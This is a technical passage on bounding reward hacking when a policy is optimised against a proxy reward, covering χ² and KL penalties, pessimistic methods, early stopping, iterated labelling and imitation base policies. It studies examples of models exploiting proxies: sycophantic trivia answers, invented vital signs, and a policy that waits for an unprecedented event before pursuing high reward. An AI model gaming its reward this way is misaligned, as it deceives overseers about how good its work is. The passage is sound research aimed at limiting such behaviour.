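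A policy that fails the condition may still increase the true reward. In the best case, the true reward leans towards the shift instead of away from it, so the angle between them is θ − φ and the gain is r·m plus the term that the worst case subtracts. For r = 0.3, m = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the true gain therefore lies between −0.15 and 0.69. The midpoint, r·m = 0.27, is the gain if the part of the true reward that the proxy misses stays the same on average. A designer with a weak proxy may therefore have good reason to expect a gain without being able to guarantee one.

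### Rewards made of known features

The worst-case reward for a given policy can be unrealistic. Liu and colleagues show that, on the state-action pairs the base policy visits, this reward is a linear function of the proxy and the density ratio. With the proxy held fixed, a pair's worst-case reward falls steadily as the policy visits it more often relative to the base policy. In the useless-button example, pressing the button gets a large penalty, which no designer would intend. The worst-case reward also depends on the policy being tested, whereas a real goal does not.

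Liu and colleagues raise this objection, warning that too broad a set of possible rewards makes policies overly cautious and that the worst rewards in it may be implausible. In the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato environments, their method's worst-case return stayed below the base policy's even at the correlation they selected, although the true return rose in all four.

To address this, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. In traffic, the features might be commute time, speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The weights must still give the true reward a correlation of r with the proxy. Liu and colleagues also require the weights to be non-negative, so the designer has to know whether each feature should raise or lower the reward.

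The geometry shows what this gains. Suppose the proxy is a sum of the same features, and ignore the sign requirement for now. Only the part of the shift that changes the features' averages can then affect the true return. If d is the list of changes in these averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features under the base policy, the squared length of this part is

D² = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d.

For a single feature, D is the change in its average divided by its standard deviation. D² is never larger than χ², and it replaces χ² in the exact formula:

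g ≥ r·m − √(1−r²) · √(D² − m²).

Suppose χ² is 10, mostly because of harmless changes in behaviour, but D² is 1. With r = 0.8 and m = 0.9, the general formula gives a bound of −1.10 and the feature formula gives 0.458. The useless button doesn't affect the second bound unless someone lists it as a feature. The designer also needs only feature averages, which are much easier to estimate than density ratios.

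Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how to use this structure to tighten Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. But the same replacement works there, because the remainder e is then also a sum of features, and the Cauchy–Schwarz step only has to account for the part of the shift that changes those features.

Requiring non-negative weights can only raise the worst case further, since it rules out some of the possible rewards, but the simple formula then no longer applies. Liu and colleagues get a closed form for the weights by transforming the features to be uncorrelated and equal in scale, then requiring the transformed weights to be non-negative. This is a different requirement, because each transformed weight is generally a mixture of the original ones. It may exclude rewards the designer considers possible and admit others with negative original weights.

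This version's result is easy to interpret, because the worst-case weights show which feature a policy has neglected most, and the designer can then revise the proxy. Its weakness is that the designer has to list the features and may leave out one that matters. In the traffic benchmark, the proxy combines speed, acceleration and distance, while the true reward has commute time in place of speed. In the pandemic benchmark, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In both cases, a designer who drew up the list from the proxy would have missed the feature that the policy neglects, and the bound would not cover the true reward. Liu and colleagues did not use the linear version for insulin dosing because they found many candidate measures of health and did not know how to combine them without medical expertise.

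The general bound therefore covers many rewards that nobody holds, while the linear bound can fail to cover the true reward. A sensible compromise is to use the linear bound with a generous list of features. Each added feature can raise D², which weakens the guarantee, but only slightly if the policy hardly changes that feature's average.

### Can the designer know r?

The correlation r depends on the true reward, so a designer who cannot compute that reward cannot compute r either. But people can often judge individual cases even when they cannot write down a rule. Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the base policy's state-action pairs and calculating the correlation on that sample. Fisher's z-transformation, a standard method, then gives a confidence interval for r.

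With 100 independent pairs and a sample correlation of 0.8, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. The lower end is the safe choice, because both bounds rise with r whenever the proxy gain is positive. Using it raises the ratio that a policy must exceed from 0.60 to 0.70. Steps from the same run resemble one another, so the same precision requires more than 100 steps.

Rare disasters are a more serious problem. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward in ordinary operation, but in one step out of 10,000 the base policy causes an accident that lowers the true reward by 200 times its ordinary standard deviation, and the proxy omits this loss. The accidents add 200²/10,000 = 4 to the variance of the true reward, compared with 1 from ordinary operation, so the actual correlation is 0.9/√5, or 0.40. A sample of 1,000 steps has a 90 per cent chance of containing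 no accident. It would then give a correlation near 0.9, with an interval from about 0.89 to 0.91, and the designer would require a ratio of 0.44 instead of the correct 0.92. Fisher's method assumes roughly normal data, and a sample without accidents gives no sign that this assumption is wrong.

Without any judgements of the true reward, researchers have treated r as a setting to tune. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with penalties of different strengths and reported the strength that gave the highest true return. As Liu and colleagues note, nobody can select a penalty this way when the true reward is hidden. The selected strengths are also hard to reconcile with the theorem, which calls for a penalty of √(1−r²) standard deviations of the proxy per unit of √χ². For penalties on state-action occupancy, the selected strengths correspond to a correlation of 0.98 in the traffic environment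 and 0.9998 in the pandemic simulator. If the actual correlations are lower, these penalties were weaker than the guarantee requires.

Liu and colleagues instead trained a policy for each of several values of r and chose among them by worst-case return, which can be calculated without access to the true reward. They settled on 0.3 for traffic, 0.4 for the tomato grid and the language model, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for insulin. But a good worst-case return at some r isn't evidence that the actual correlation is that high, because the return depends on the r assumed. The same traffic policy had a worst-case return of −2,795 standard deviations when they assumed r = 0.1 and −22 when they assumed r = 0.9.

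In the traffic and tomato environments, training with r around 0.3 or 0.4 gave the most robust policies over a range of assumed correlations, and Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a moderate value. They also propose, but leave to future work, a method that avoids choosing r. For each possible r, it would compare a policy's worst-case return with the best worst-case return that any policy achieves at that r, then pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Keeping the base policy would score badly because it forgoes the gains available if the proxy is good, and so would a policy that relies on the proxy completely. The method would hedge across all possible values of r, but a certificate for a particular policy would still depend on the actual correlation.

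## When the proxy is learned from data

A designer can only guess how closely a hand-written proxy follows the true reward. If the proxy is instead learned from people's labels of some of the base policy's behaviour, the designer can measure how well it predicts those labels. But the optimised policy visits other states and actions, where the proxy may be less accurate.

### How error grows with the shift

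Write u = R̃ − R for the proxy's error on a state-action pair, and η for its root-mean-square size under the base policy, √E_b[u²]. The gap between a policy's proxy return and its true return is the average of u over that policy's visits. The density ratio w turns this into an average over the base policy's visits, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|J(π,R̃) − J(π,R)| = |E_b[w·u]| ≤ √E_b[w²] · √E_b[u²] = η · √(1+χ²).

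The last step holds because w has mean 1 and variance χ². In the running example, the policy that never acts has a χ² of 5.26, so with an error of 0.1 the gap can be at most 0.25. A proxy that gives a reward of 0.25 for waiting and is exact everywhere else produces this gap. Waiting makes up 16 per cent of the base policy's visits, so the root-mean-square error there is 0.1, but the policy that never acts incurs the full error of 0.25 at every step.

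For the gain over the base policy, the same argument gives

J(π,R) − J(π_b,R) ≥ J(π,R̃) − J(π_b,R̃) − η · √χ².

A constant error in the proxy does no harm here, so η can be the standard deviation of the error. Unlike the bounds based on correlation, this guarantee is in units of reward. In the running example, a proxy could give the same score to the base policy and the policy that never acts only if the standard deviation of its error were at least 0.84/√5.26, or 0.37. A proxy that assigned 0.84 to everything would have an error of that size.

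### From low error to high correlation

A learned proxy with a small error is also an r-correlated proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues state in Lemma A.8 that if the proxy's mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε·σ², where σ² is the variance of the true reward under that policy, then r is at least 1 − ε.

The proof expands the mean squared error. With σ̃ for the proxy's standard deviation, cov for the covariance of the two rewards and d for the difference between their means,

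E_b[u²] = σ² + σ̃² − 2·cov + d².

The left-hand side is at most ε·σ² and d² is never negative, so

2·cov ≥ (1−ε)·σ² + σ̃² ≥ (1−ε)·(σ² + σ̃²).

Since σ² + σ̃² is at least 2σσ̃, dividing by 2σσ̃ gives r ≥ 1 − ε.

The second inequality in that chain makes the lemma's bound weaker than necessary. Applying the last step directly to (1−ε)·σ² and σ̃² gives r ≥ √(1−ε). This is tight because a least-squares regression that leaves a share ε of the variance unexplained has a correlation of exactly √(1−ε). In the bounds for correlated proxies, the penalty on the shift is proportional to √(1−r²). For ε = 0.1, this factor is 0.44 under the lemma and 0.32 under the stronger version, so the designer can use a weaker penalty.

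### What comparisons leave open

The lemma assumes that someone can measure the squared error. Language-model developers often collect comparisons instead, asking people which of two responses to a prompt is better. The usual model of such data, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers response a to response b as 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the true reward of a minus that of b.

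This formula depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone changes neither the preferences nor the best policy under a KL penalty. But it can greatly change the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. If the true reward has variance 1 within each prompt and the same average for every prompt, a proxy that adds an arbitrary prompt-specific amount with variance 9 has a correlation of 0.32 with it. The two rewards still rank all policies identically, because a policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives. The remedy is to subtract from each reward its average under the base policy for that prompt before computing errors or correlations.

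Even when numerical ratings exist, training on differences between them can help. Lee and colleagues compare this with training on the ratings directly when the ratings contain a prompt-specific disturbance that the reward model cannot represent. For a finite set of candidate models, taking differences removes the disturbance from their error bound. For linear models, neither approach is always better, because differences between responses may contain less usable variation than the ratings.

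The missing term matters more for an agent that moves between states. In the running example, comparing single actions in state 1 shows that acting is better than waiting by 1. A proxy that gives a reward of 6 for acting, 5 for waiting and 1 in state 2 fits every such comparison. Under this proxy, never acting returns 5 and acting at once returns about 1.05, so optimisation leads to never acting, which is the worst possible policy. Comparisons between whole runs would reveal the error.

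Comparisons also give little information about the size of large differences, because people almost always choose the better response. In a thousand comparisons, they would choose the worse one about seven times at D = 5 and two or three times at D = 6.

### Low error with high regret

Regret is a policy's shortfall in true return from the best policy. Let π be the policy that maximises the proxy and π* the one that maximises the true reward. Since π has at least as high a proxy return as π*, its regret is at most the sum of the two policies' gaps between proxy and true return:

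regret ≤ η · ( √(1+χ²(π)) + √(1+χ²(π*)) ).

The first term depends on which state-action pairs the optimised policy visits, and optimisation pushes the policy towards pairs that the proxy overrates. The second term depends on whether the base policy's data cover good behaviour.

Suppose a language model's responses all have a true reward of 0.5, except for one in 10,000, which has a true reward of 0. The proxy gives that response a reward of 1 and is exact on the rest. Its root-mean-square error is √0.0001, or 0.01, so the proxy looks very accurate. Optimising it without a penalty produces only the overrated response, and the true return falls from about 0.5 to 0.

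If the base policy visits every state-action pair with probability at least p, then 1+χ² is at most 1/p for every policy, and the regret is at most 2η/√p. For a fixed base policy with full coverage, regret goes to zero as the error η does. But no error above zero is low enough for every base policy, because a proxy with error η can overrate an outcome of probability η² by a full point. With p = 0.0001, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an error below 0.0005. Language models give many responses far smaller probabilities than that p, so the guarantee is of no practical use for them.

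A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. In the example, the policy that maximises proxy return minus β·KL multiplies the odds of the overrated response by e^(0.5/β). At β = 0.1, this response makes up 1.5 per cent of the output. At β = 0.05, it makes up 69 per cent, and the true return is 0.16.

Drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score has a similar weakness. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) gives a lower bound using a bad response that the reward model ranks highest and that appears among the n draws with at least constant probability. If each draw produces this response with probability 1/n, a proxy with root-mean-square error η can overrate it by √n·η. With n = 100 and η = 0.05, the overrating is 0.5 and the response appears in 63 per cent of batches, so the average gap between proxy and true return is 0.32. The χ² divergence of best-of-100 is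 at most 49, for which the change-of-measure bound gives 0.35, close to the gap in this example.

### Pessimism

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, who train policies from fixed records of past behaviour, have long studied this problem. They use a concentrability coefficient to measure how well the records cover a policy. Huang and colleagues use the density ratio w averaged under the policy, C = E_π[w], which equals 1 + χ². A method that maximises an estimated reward needs enough data to cover every policy it might choose. Single-policy concentrability is a better guarantee because it depends only on C for the policy one wants to match.

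Pessimism achieves this. The learner subtracts from each policy's estimated return the largest error that the data allow, and maximises the result. With the bound on gains from above, the objective is the proxy gain over the base policy minus η·√χ². The true gain of the chosen policy is at least its score on this objective. That score is at least the score of any other policy π*, which in turn is at least the true gain of π* minus 2η·√χ²(π*). So

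J(π*,R) − J(π,R) ≤ 2η · √χ²(π*).

The guarantee no longer depends on the divergence of the chosen policy. Setting π* to the base policy shows that the learner never does worse than the base policy. In the running example, the best policy acts at once and has a χ² of 0.19. With an error of 0.1, the pessimistic learner's return is therefore at least 0.91, compared with 0.84 for the base policy and 1 for the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues arrived at an objective of the same form, with a coefficient that depends on the correlation instead of the error.

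Huang and colleagues apply pessimism to preference data with χPO, which modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy satisfies β·log w = reward − constant, where the constant depends only on the prompt. Any policy therefore implies a reward, and DPO fits the policy whose implied reward best predicts the comparisons. The constant cancels because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. χPO replaces log w with w + log w, which corresponds to adding half the χ² divergence to the KL penalty.

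This change limits how far the error can grow. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL penalty allows density ratios up to e^(1/β), while the combined penalty allows at most 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.05, these limits are about 500 million and 21. With the same β, the overrated response in the example above would make up less than 0.1 per cent of outputs under the combined penalty, compared with 69 per cent under KL. A KL penalty with β = 0.23 would suppress the response equally well but would also hold back more of the small improvements, for which the two penalties differ less at the same β.

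With n comparisons, Huang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p and up to a constant factor,

J(π*,R) − J(π,R) ≤ V · e^(2R_max) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/p) / n ).

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V bounds the differences between implied rewards. The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and R_max, that both responses in each comparison come from the base policy, and that the candidates include the best policy under the combined penalty. It also requires β to be tuned to C(π*). If C(π*) is unknown, the bound contains C(π*) instead of its square root.

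The bound's numerical value is rarely informative, since e^(2R_max) is already about 22,000 when R_max = 5. Huang and colleagues note that such exponential factors appear in all earlier work on this preference model. They arise because choices become nearly certain when reward differences are large. The bound is more useful for showing how the data requirement grows with C, since matching a policy with ten times the C takes ten times as many comparisons. Huang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes partly from the training method, because DPO lacks this guarantee with the same data.

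For reward hacking, the assumption that the error shrinks as n grows is doubtful. If people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, more comparisons make the proxy better at predicting their preferences but not at predicting correctness. Its error relative to the true reward then stays above some level however large n is, and pessimism protects the designer only if η includes this remaining error. Held-out comparisons from the same people will not reveal the error, because they contain the same bias.

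### Stopping at a limiting angle

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, also guard against the worst true reward compatible with the proxy, but they assume that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. To measure this angle, they treat each reward function as a vector with one coordinate per state-action pair and keep only its components along the directions in which changing the policy can change the occupancy measure.

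In an idealised model, training starts from a random policy and always moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. At first it can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ, the angle between the two rewards, is below 90 degrees. When it reaches a face of the polytope of possible occupancy measures, it must turn and follow that face. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and eventually the true reward may fall.

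Their theorem gives the exact point at which this becomes possible. Some reward within θ of the proxy falls when the policy changes from π to π′ if and only if

[ J(π′,R̃) − J(π,R̃) ] / ‖μ_π′ − μ_π‖ < sin θ · ‖R̃‖,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length and ‖R̃‖ counts only the directions open to policies. Training should stop before the first such step. For θ = 30 degrees, this is when a step gains less than half as much proxy return as a step of the same length straight along the proxy. The condition matches the one for a certified gain from a correlated proxy, where the angles θ and φ had to add up to less than 90 degrees.

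The angle based on correlation weights each state-action pair by how often the base policy visits it, while the angle used by Karwowski and colleagues weights all pairs equally. In the sprinkler example, the correlation of 0.9955 corresponds to an angle of 5 degrees. With the same figures in a single state with 20 actions, one of which the proxy overrates, the unweighted angle is 34 degrees. A small unweighted angle therefore offers protection without any measure of shift from a base policy, but the designer must know that the proxy is good even for pairs the base policy never visits.

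Commenters on the post announcing the work, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that real proxies fail because they break down outside familiar conditions. One of the researchers agreed that two rewards can seem close on familiar behaviour but be far apart by the group's measure, and said that many of the method's quantities are hard to estimate. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer sets θ too low.

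Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids, trees and random decision processes. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 combinations of settings. Stopping early prevented the fall in every case, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. Reward is lost because the rule stops as soon as any one compatible reward could fall, even though most of the others would still rise.

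### Gathering fresh labels

Instead of ending training at that point, a designer could collect more labels and continue. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes the usual version, in which the designer collects preferences on a policy's responses, trains a reward model on them, optimises the policy against that model and repeats the cycle.

Fresh labels lower the reward model's error where the policy now is, so the designer can measure the next shift from there, although the policy stays as far from the base policy as before. Suppose that in each of four rounds the density ratio between the new policy and the previous one is at most 5. The final policy may then visit some state-action pairs up to 625 times as often as the base policy. With labels from the base policy alone and an error of 0.02, the bound subtracts up to 0.02 · √624, or 0.50, from the proxy gain.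 With new labels in each round and the same error under the policy that starts the round, it subtracts up to 0.02 · √4 per round, or 0.16 in total. The smaller total depends on the reward model reaching that accuracy every time, which requires new labels and a new training run in each round.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask where to spend a limited number of labels before the final optimisation. Their proxy is a language model acting as a judge, which they correct using the labels. For a KL penalty with coefficient β, they prove that the shortfall in penalised true return is at most

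(1/(2β)) · (coverage factor) · (variance of the remaining error where the labels were drawn).

The coverage factor is the largest density ratio between the labelled distribution and any policy that optimising a reward between the corrected proxy and the true reward could produce. Labelling only samples from the base policy can make this factor very large, because those samples seldom include the rare outputs that optimisation will favour.

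Labelling the outputs of a policy already optimised against the judge can find one exploit and miss another. With β = 0.05, if two exploits are equally rare before optimisation and the judge scores one 0.2 higher, the optimised policy produces that one about 55 times as often. Once labels correct its score, the next optimised policy favours the other exploit. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead sample from an "envelope" distribution. To build it, they consider every reward within a chosen distance of the judge's, find the highest probability that optimisation against any of them would give each output, and rescale these probabilities to sum to 1. In practice, they draw outputs from the policy optimised against the judge and keep the less probable ones more often. The method assumes that the true reward lies within the chosen distance, which they say one typically cannot verify.

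In one experiment, a language model answers trivia questions after a user has suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewards agreement with the user. Optimising against the uncorrected judge raises the error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. In a second experiment, a model writes clinical notes from transcripts, and the judge rewards complete records of vital signs, even if they are invented. In this experiment, a separate model rewrites the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes.

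| Result | Before optimisation | Labels from the base policy | Labels from the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers, 256 labels | 3.1% | above 33% | 2.1% |
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality score of notes | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

In the trivia task, labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base policy. The clinical result is weaker evidence about true reward, because a stronger language model stood in for physicians in labelling the notes and scoring the results. Neither the labels nor the quality scores would reveal a mistake that this model makes consistently. The envelope labels raised quality by only 0.007 over the untrained model, so their main benefit was preventing the damage that optimisation caused when the labels came from the base policy.

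## What the base policy must be like

All the bounds compare the optimised policy with the base policy, so a poor choice of base policy can make them useless even when every other assumption holds.

### Behaviour the base policy never shows

The χ² bounds need the support condition, because χ² is infinite without it. No other proof could remove this requirement, because correlation under the base policy does not constrain the reward on state-action pairs that the policy never visits. As Liu and colleagues point out, the worst-case reward on those pairs can be arbitrarily bad. If the base policy visits a pair with probability p > 0, however small, the true reward there can be at most √((1−p)/p) standard deviations below its average, since a lower value would by itself make the variance too large. For p = 10⁻⁶, the limit is about 1,000 standard deviations.

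The bounds are equally uninformative about good behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues mention the case where a policy could improve both rewards, but only by visiting a state-action pair that the base policy never visits. The running example becomes such a case if the base policy never acts and so never reaches state 2. That base policy also earns the same reward at every step, so the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is undefined.

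Suppose instead that the base policy acts with probability 0.0001 at each step. It then spends 1 per cent of its time acting or in state 2, and the policy that acts at once has a χ² of about 100. The support condition holds, so the bound applies. But the designer has to check the proxy on that 1 per cent of visits, and a random sample of 100 pairs has a 37 per cent chance of including none of those visits.

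The total variation bound does not need the support condition, because it relies on the known range of the reward where the χ² bounds rely on coverage.

Language models usually give every possible token some probability, so the condition formally holds for every response. This is little help if the base policy gives a response with probability 10⁻²⁰, because a policy that always gives that response has a χ² of 10²⁰.

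### Improvements that the bound cannot certify

Even when a policy meets the support condition, the bound may be unable to certify an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues state in Lemma A.3 that, for any r between 0 and 1, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy where some policy meets the condition and beats the base policy on both rewards, but the lower bound in their Theorem 5.1 is not above zero for any policy.

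In their construction for r = ½, the agent chooses between two actions in state 1 and has no choice in state 2.

| State and action | Share of base policy's visits | Share if always choosing the first action | True reward | Proxy reward | A rival true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, first action | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State 1, second action | 1/3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

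Always choosing the first action raises the true return by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy return by 0.41. Its χ² is 0.67, so the theorem guarantees only that the true return falls by no more than 0.60, and in the exact worst case it falls by 0.41. No other policy has a certified gain either. Policies can change only the probability of the first action, which changes the proxy gain m and √χ² in the same proportion, so m/√χ² never exceeds 0.5, and a certified gain requires 0.87.

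The last column shows why the guarantee is negative. The rival reward also has a correlation of ½ with the proxy, but under it the same policy loses 0.41 standard deviations, exactly the worst case. A designer who knows only the correlation cannot tell which reward is the true one.

In this example, three quarters of the proxy's variance comes from the difference between the two states, which no policy can influence. The designer could get a more useful correlation by subtracting from each reward its average in the same state under the base policy, as with prompts. The correlation then becomes 1 for the true reward and −1 for the rival, and the theorem guarantees the full gain of 0.82. The same step works throughout the proof of Lemma A.3, because only one state ever offers a choice. It does not work in environments where actions affect which states come next, because differences between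 states then matter.

Lemma A.4 shows the opposite: for every r, there is an environment where the lower bound can be positive and any policy that maximises it also maximises the true return. The printed proof mistakenly halves the χ² divergence, and its example works only for r above ½. In that example, at r = 0.8, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.097 standard deviations, while the actual gain is 0.212.

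A different example proves the lemma for every r. It has two equally likely states, each with two actions that the base policy chooses equally often. The proxy is 1 for the first action and −1 for the second. The true reward is r times the proxy, plus √(1−r²) in one state and minus √(1−r²) in the other, so its correlation with the proxy is exactly r. Always choosing the first action is best under the true reward. This policy changes visits in exact proportion to the proxy, so m and √χ² are both 1, and the lower bound is (1 − √(1−r²))/r. No other policy has a higher lower bound. The policy's actual gain is r, which is also the lower bound given by the formula of Liu and colleagues.

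Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that general conditions for a positive bound are hard to state, and rely on experiments instead. A designer who knows r can still calculate the bound for any policy after training it.

### Near-optimal and capable base policies

A certified gain over the base policy does not show how close the result is to the best possible policy. If we also assume that the base policy's true return is within ε standard deviations of the optimum, then by Corollary A.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues, the optimised policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most ε minus the certified gain. With ε = 0.5, a certified gain of 0.375 limits the shortfall to 0.125, while a certified gain of −0.375 allows a shortfall as large as 0.875. The proof is a subtraction, so the corollary also works with the exact worst case. The optimum here is the best of all policies, including those that visit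 new states. The designer has to assume ε because the base policy's data cannot be used to determine how much better an unseen strategy might be.

A base policy far from the optimum leaves more to gain, but if it rarely succeeds, the χ² bounds make a large gain hard to certify. Suppose the base policy solves a task with probability p, and a new policy always solves it but otherwise behaves the same. Let b be how much success raises the proxy, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy due to everything else. With r = 0.8, the gain is certifiable only if b exceeds 0.75/√(p(1−p)). This threshold is 1.5 if the base policy succeeds half the time, 7.5 if it succeeds once in 100 attempts, and 750 if it succeeds once in a million. Success quickly becomes rare as tasks get longer. If 20 steps must all go right, a base policy that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in 36 per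 cent of attempts, but one that gets each step right 50 per cent of the time succeeds about once in a million.

The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the base policy is already capable, as it often is in language-model training today. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 37.5 to 75.7 per cent. If we only distinguish right answers from wrong ones, this change needs a χ² of 0.62, compared with 9.7 for a smaller model that went from 3.0 to 56.2 per cent. The full divergences are larger because the wording of the answers also changes. But capability on ordinary tasks does not help with problems that the base policy almost never solves, and those problems may be the reason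 for training it further.

### Imitations of a trusted person

A designer may trust a person's behaviour but have only a model that imitates it. Training the imitation keeps the KL from the person to the imitation low, and a penalty keeps the KL from the optimised policy to the imitation low. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, observe that the KL from the optimised policy to the person can still be infinite. Suppose the person never runs a destructive command, but the imitation runs it with probability 0.005. The KL from the person to the imitation is only 0.005. If the optimised policy copies the imitation exactly, its KL to the imitation is zero, but its KL to the person is infinite.

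Total variation distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so for rewards between 0 and 1, the loss relative to the person is at most the policy's distance from the imitation plus the imitation's distance from the person. Cohen and colleagues still consider total variation a worse constraint than KL divergence. They prove that a policy optimised under a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy, even when the imitation is perfect. A limit of 0.01 could allow the policy to cause, in one run out of 100, a catastrophe that the person would never cause. A finite KL divergence from a perfect imitation rules this out.

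The correlation r should also be measured on the imitation's own behaviour, since the imitation is the base policy. Records of the person leave out situations that only the imitation gets into, so a designer can't use them to learn about the proxy there.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealised imitator that keeps every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will pursue high reward. If the switch takes Δ extra bits to describe, the second explanation starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. The event has never happened, so the data cannot lower this ratio. An optimised policy can therefore wait for the event and then pursue high reward with certainty, and its KL from the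 imitator over the entire remaining run will be at most Δ·log 2, or about 14 nats for a 20-bit switch.

Training the imitator on more of the person's behaviour hardly helps. The amount of data affects the theorem only through the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur. This complexity increases over time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Since they assume that near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous, they conclude that only a fairly tight KL limit would be safe.

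A χ² limit would restrict the switch more. If the imitator switches with probability 2⁻²⁰, a policy that always switches has a χ² of about a million. A limit of 100 would still let a policy switch in about 1 per cent of runs, which may be too many if the result is a catastrophe.

No real system runs this idealised imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. The optimised policy plays a teacher, the unmodified model plays the student, and the reward is how positive the student's replies sound. The policy is designed to keep its total KL from the base model within 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which scored as neutral, or half the maximum reward. Most of the KL came from the first few empty replies, because after those the base model already made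 further silence likely. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time.

GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the base model to the 10-nat policy in 85 per cent of cases and to the 20-nat policy in 89 per cent. If a policy within a 10-nat limit almost always does something, the base model does the same thing in at least one in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence that often, so they infer that the policy is further from human behaviour than from the base model. They did not measure the distance from human behaviour, and the silence was harmless. The experiment supports the claim that an optimised policy can steer an imitation into simple, unlikely behaviour with only a small KL divergence, but it does not test the claim about unprecedented events.

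One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every explanation of the person's behaviour that remains plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose there are only two actions, and three explanations give the destructive one probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The imitator then gives the destructive action probability 0 and the other action 0.98. With the remaining probability of 0.02, it asks a person for help. As long as the correct explanation is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person being imitated, so the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least its KL divergence from that person. The same argument works for χ² divergence.

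The probability that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero over time, but someone has to be available to answer. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate one, but they hesitate to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is strong reason to think the ensemble covers every plausible explanation.

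### Base policies that already exploit the proxy

Any harm the base policy already does is in addition to the loss the bounds allow. The bounds also allow a larger increase in a harmful action when the base policy takes that action more often. Under a χ² limit of 10, a policy can raise the frequency of a harmful action from 0.01 per cent to about 3 per cent, or from 1 per cent to about 32 per cent.

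A base policy that exploits the proxy also makes further exploitation look like a small shift. In the tomato grid, a base policy that stood in the sprinkler in one step out of 1,000 gave a correlation of 0.9955. Suppose a new base policy stands there half the time, the proxy still overstates the reward there by three standard deviations, and the true reward otherwise varies there as it does elsewhere. The correlation then falls to 0.55. A policy that always stands in the sprinkler has a χ² of only 1 from the new base policy, compared with 999 from the earlier one. Its actual gain in true reward is 0. The theorem correctly guarantees a gain of 0 when the new correlation is used, but with the old correlation it would wrongly guarantee a gain of 0.74 standard deviations.

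The proxy is most likely to be accurate for the behaviour its designer had in mind when writing it or, as Laidlaw notes, the behaviour that supplied the data it was learned from. Choosing a base policy that behaves this way can conflict with wanting a capable one, because the most capable policy available may already have been trained hard on the same proxy.

### Re-basing on each newly trained policy

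Some training methods make each newly trained policy the base policy for the next round. Each guarantee then covers only one round, and the permitted losses add up. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation limit of 0.05 per round, ten rounds allow a loss of up to 0.5. The guarantees based on correlation also add up, once the designer converts each from standard deviations to units of reward. If every round has a certified gain, the final policy is better than the first, but the designer must measure r again in each round, under the policy that starts it.

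Ackermann and colleagues show that, for a KL penalty on single responses, k rounds of re-basing with coefficient β have the same optimum as one round with β/k, because each round multiplies the probability of a response by a constant times e^(R̃/β). In the earlier example of a rare, overrated response, a second round at β = 0.1 raises that response's share of the output from 1.5 to 69 per cent, and a third raises it to 99.7 per cent.

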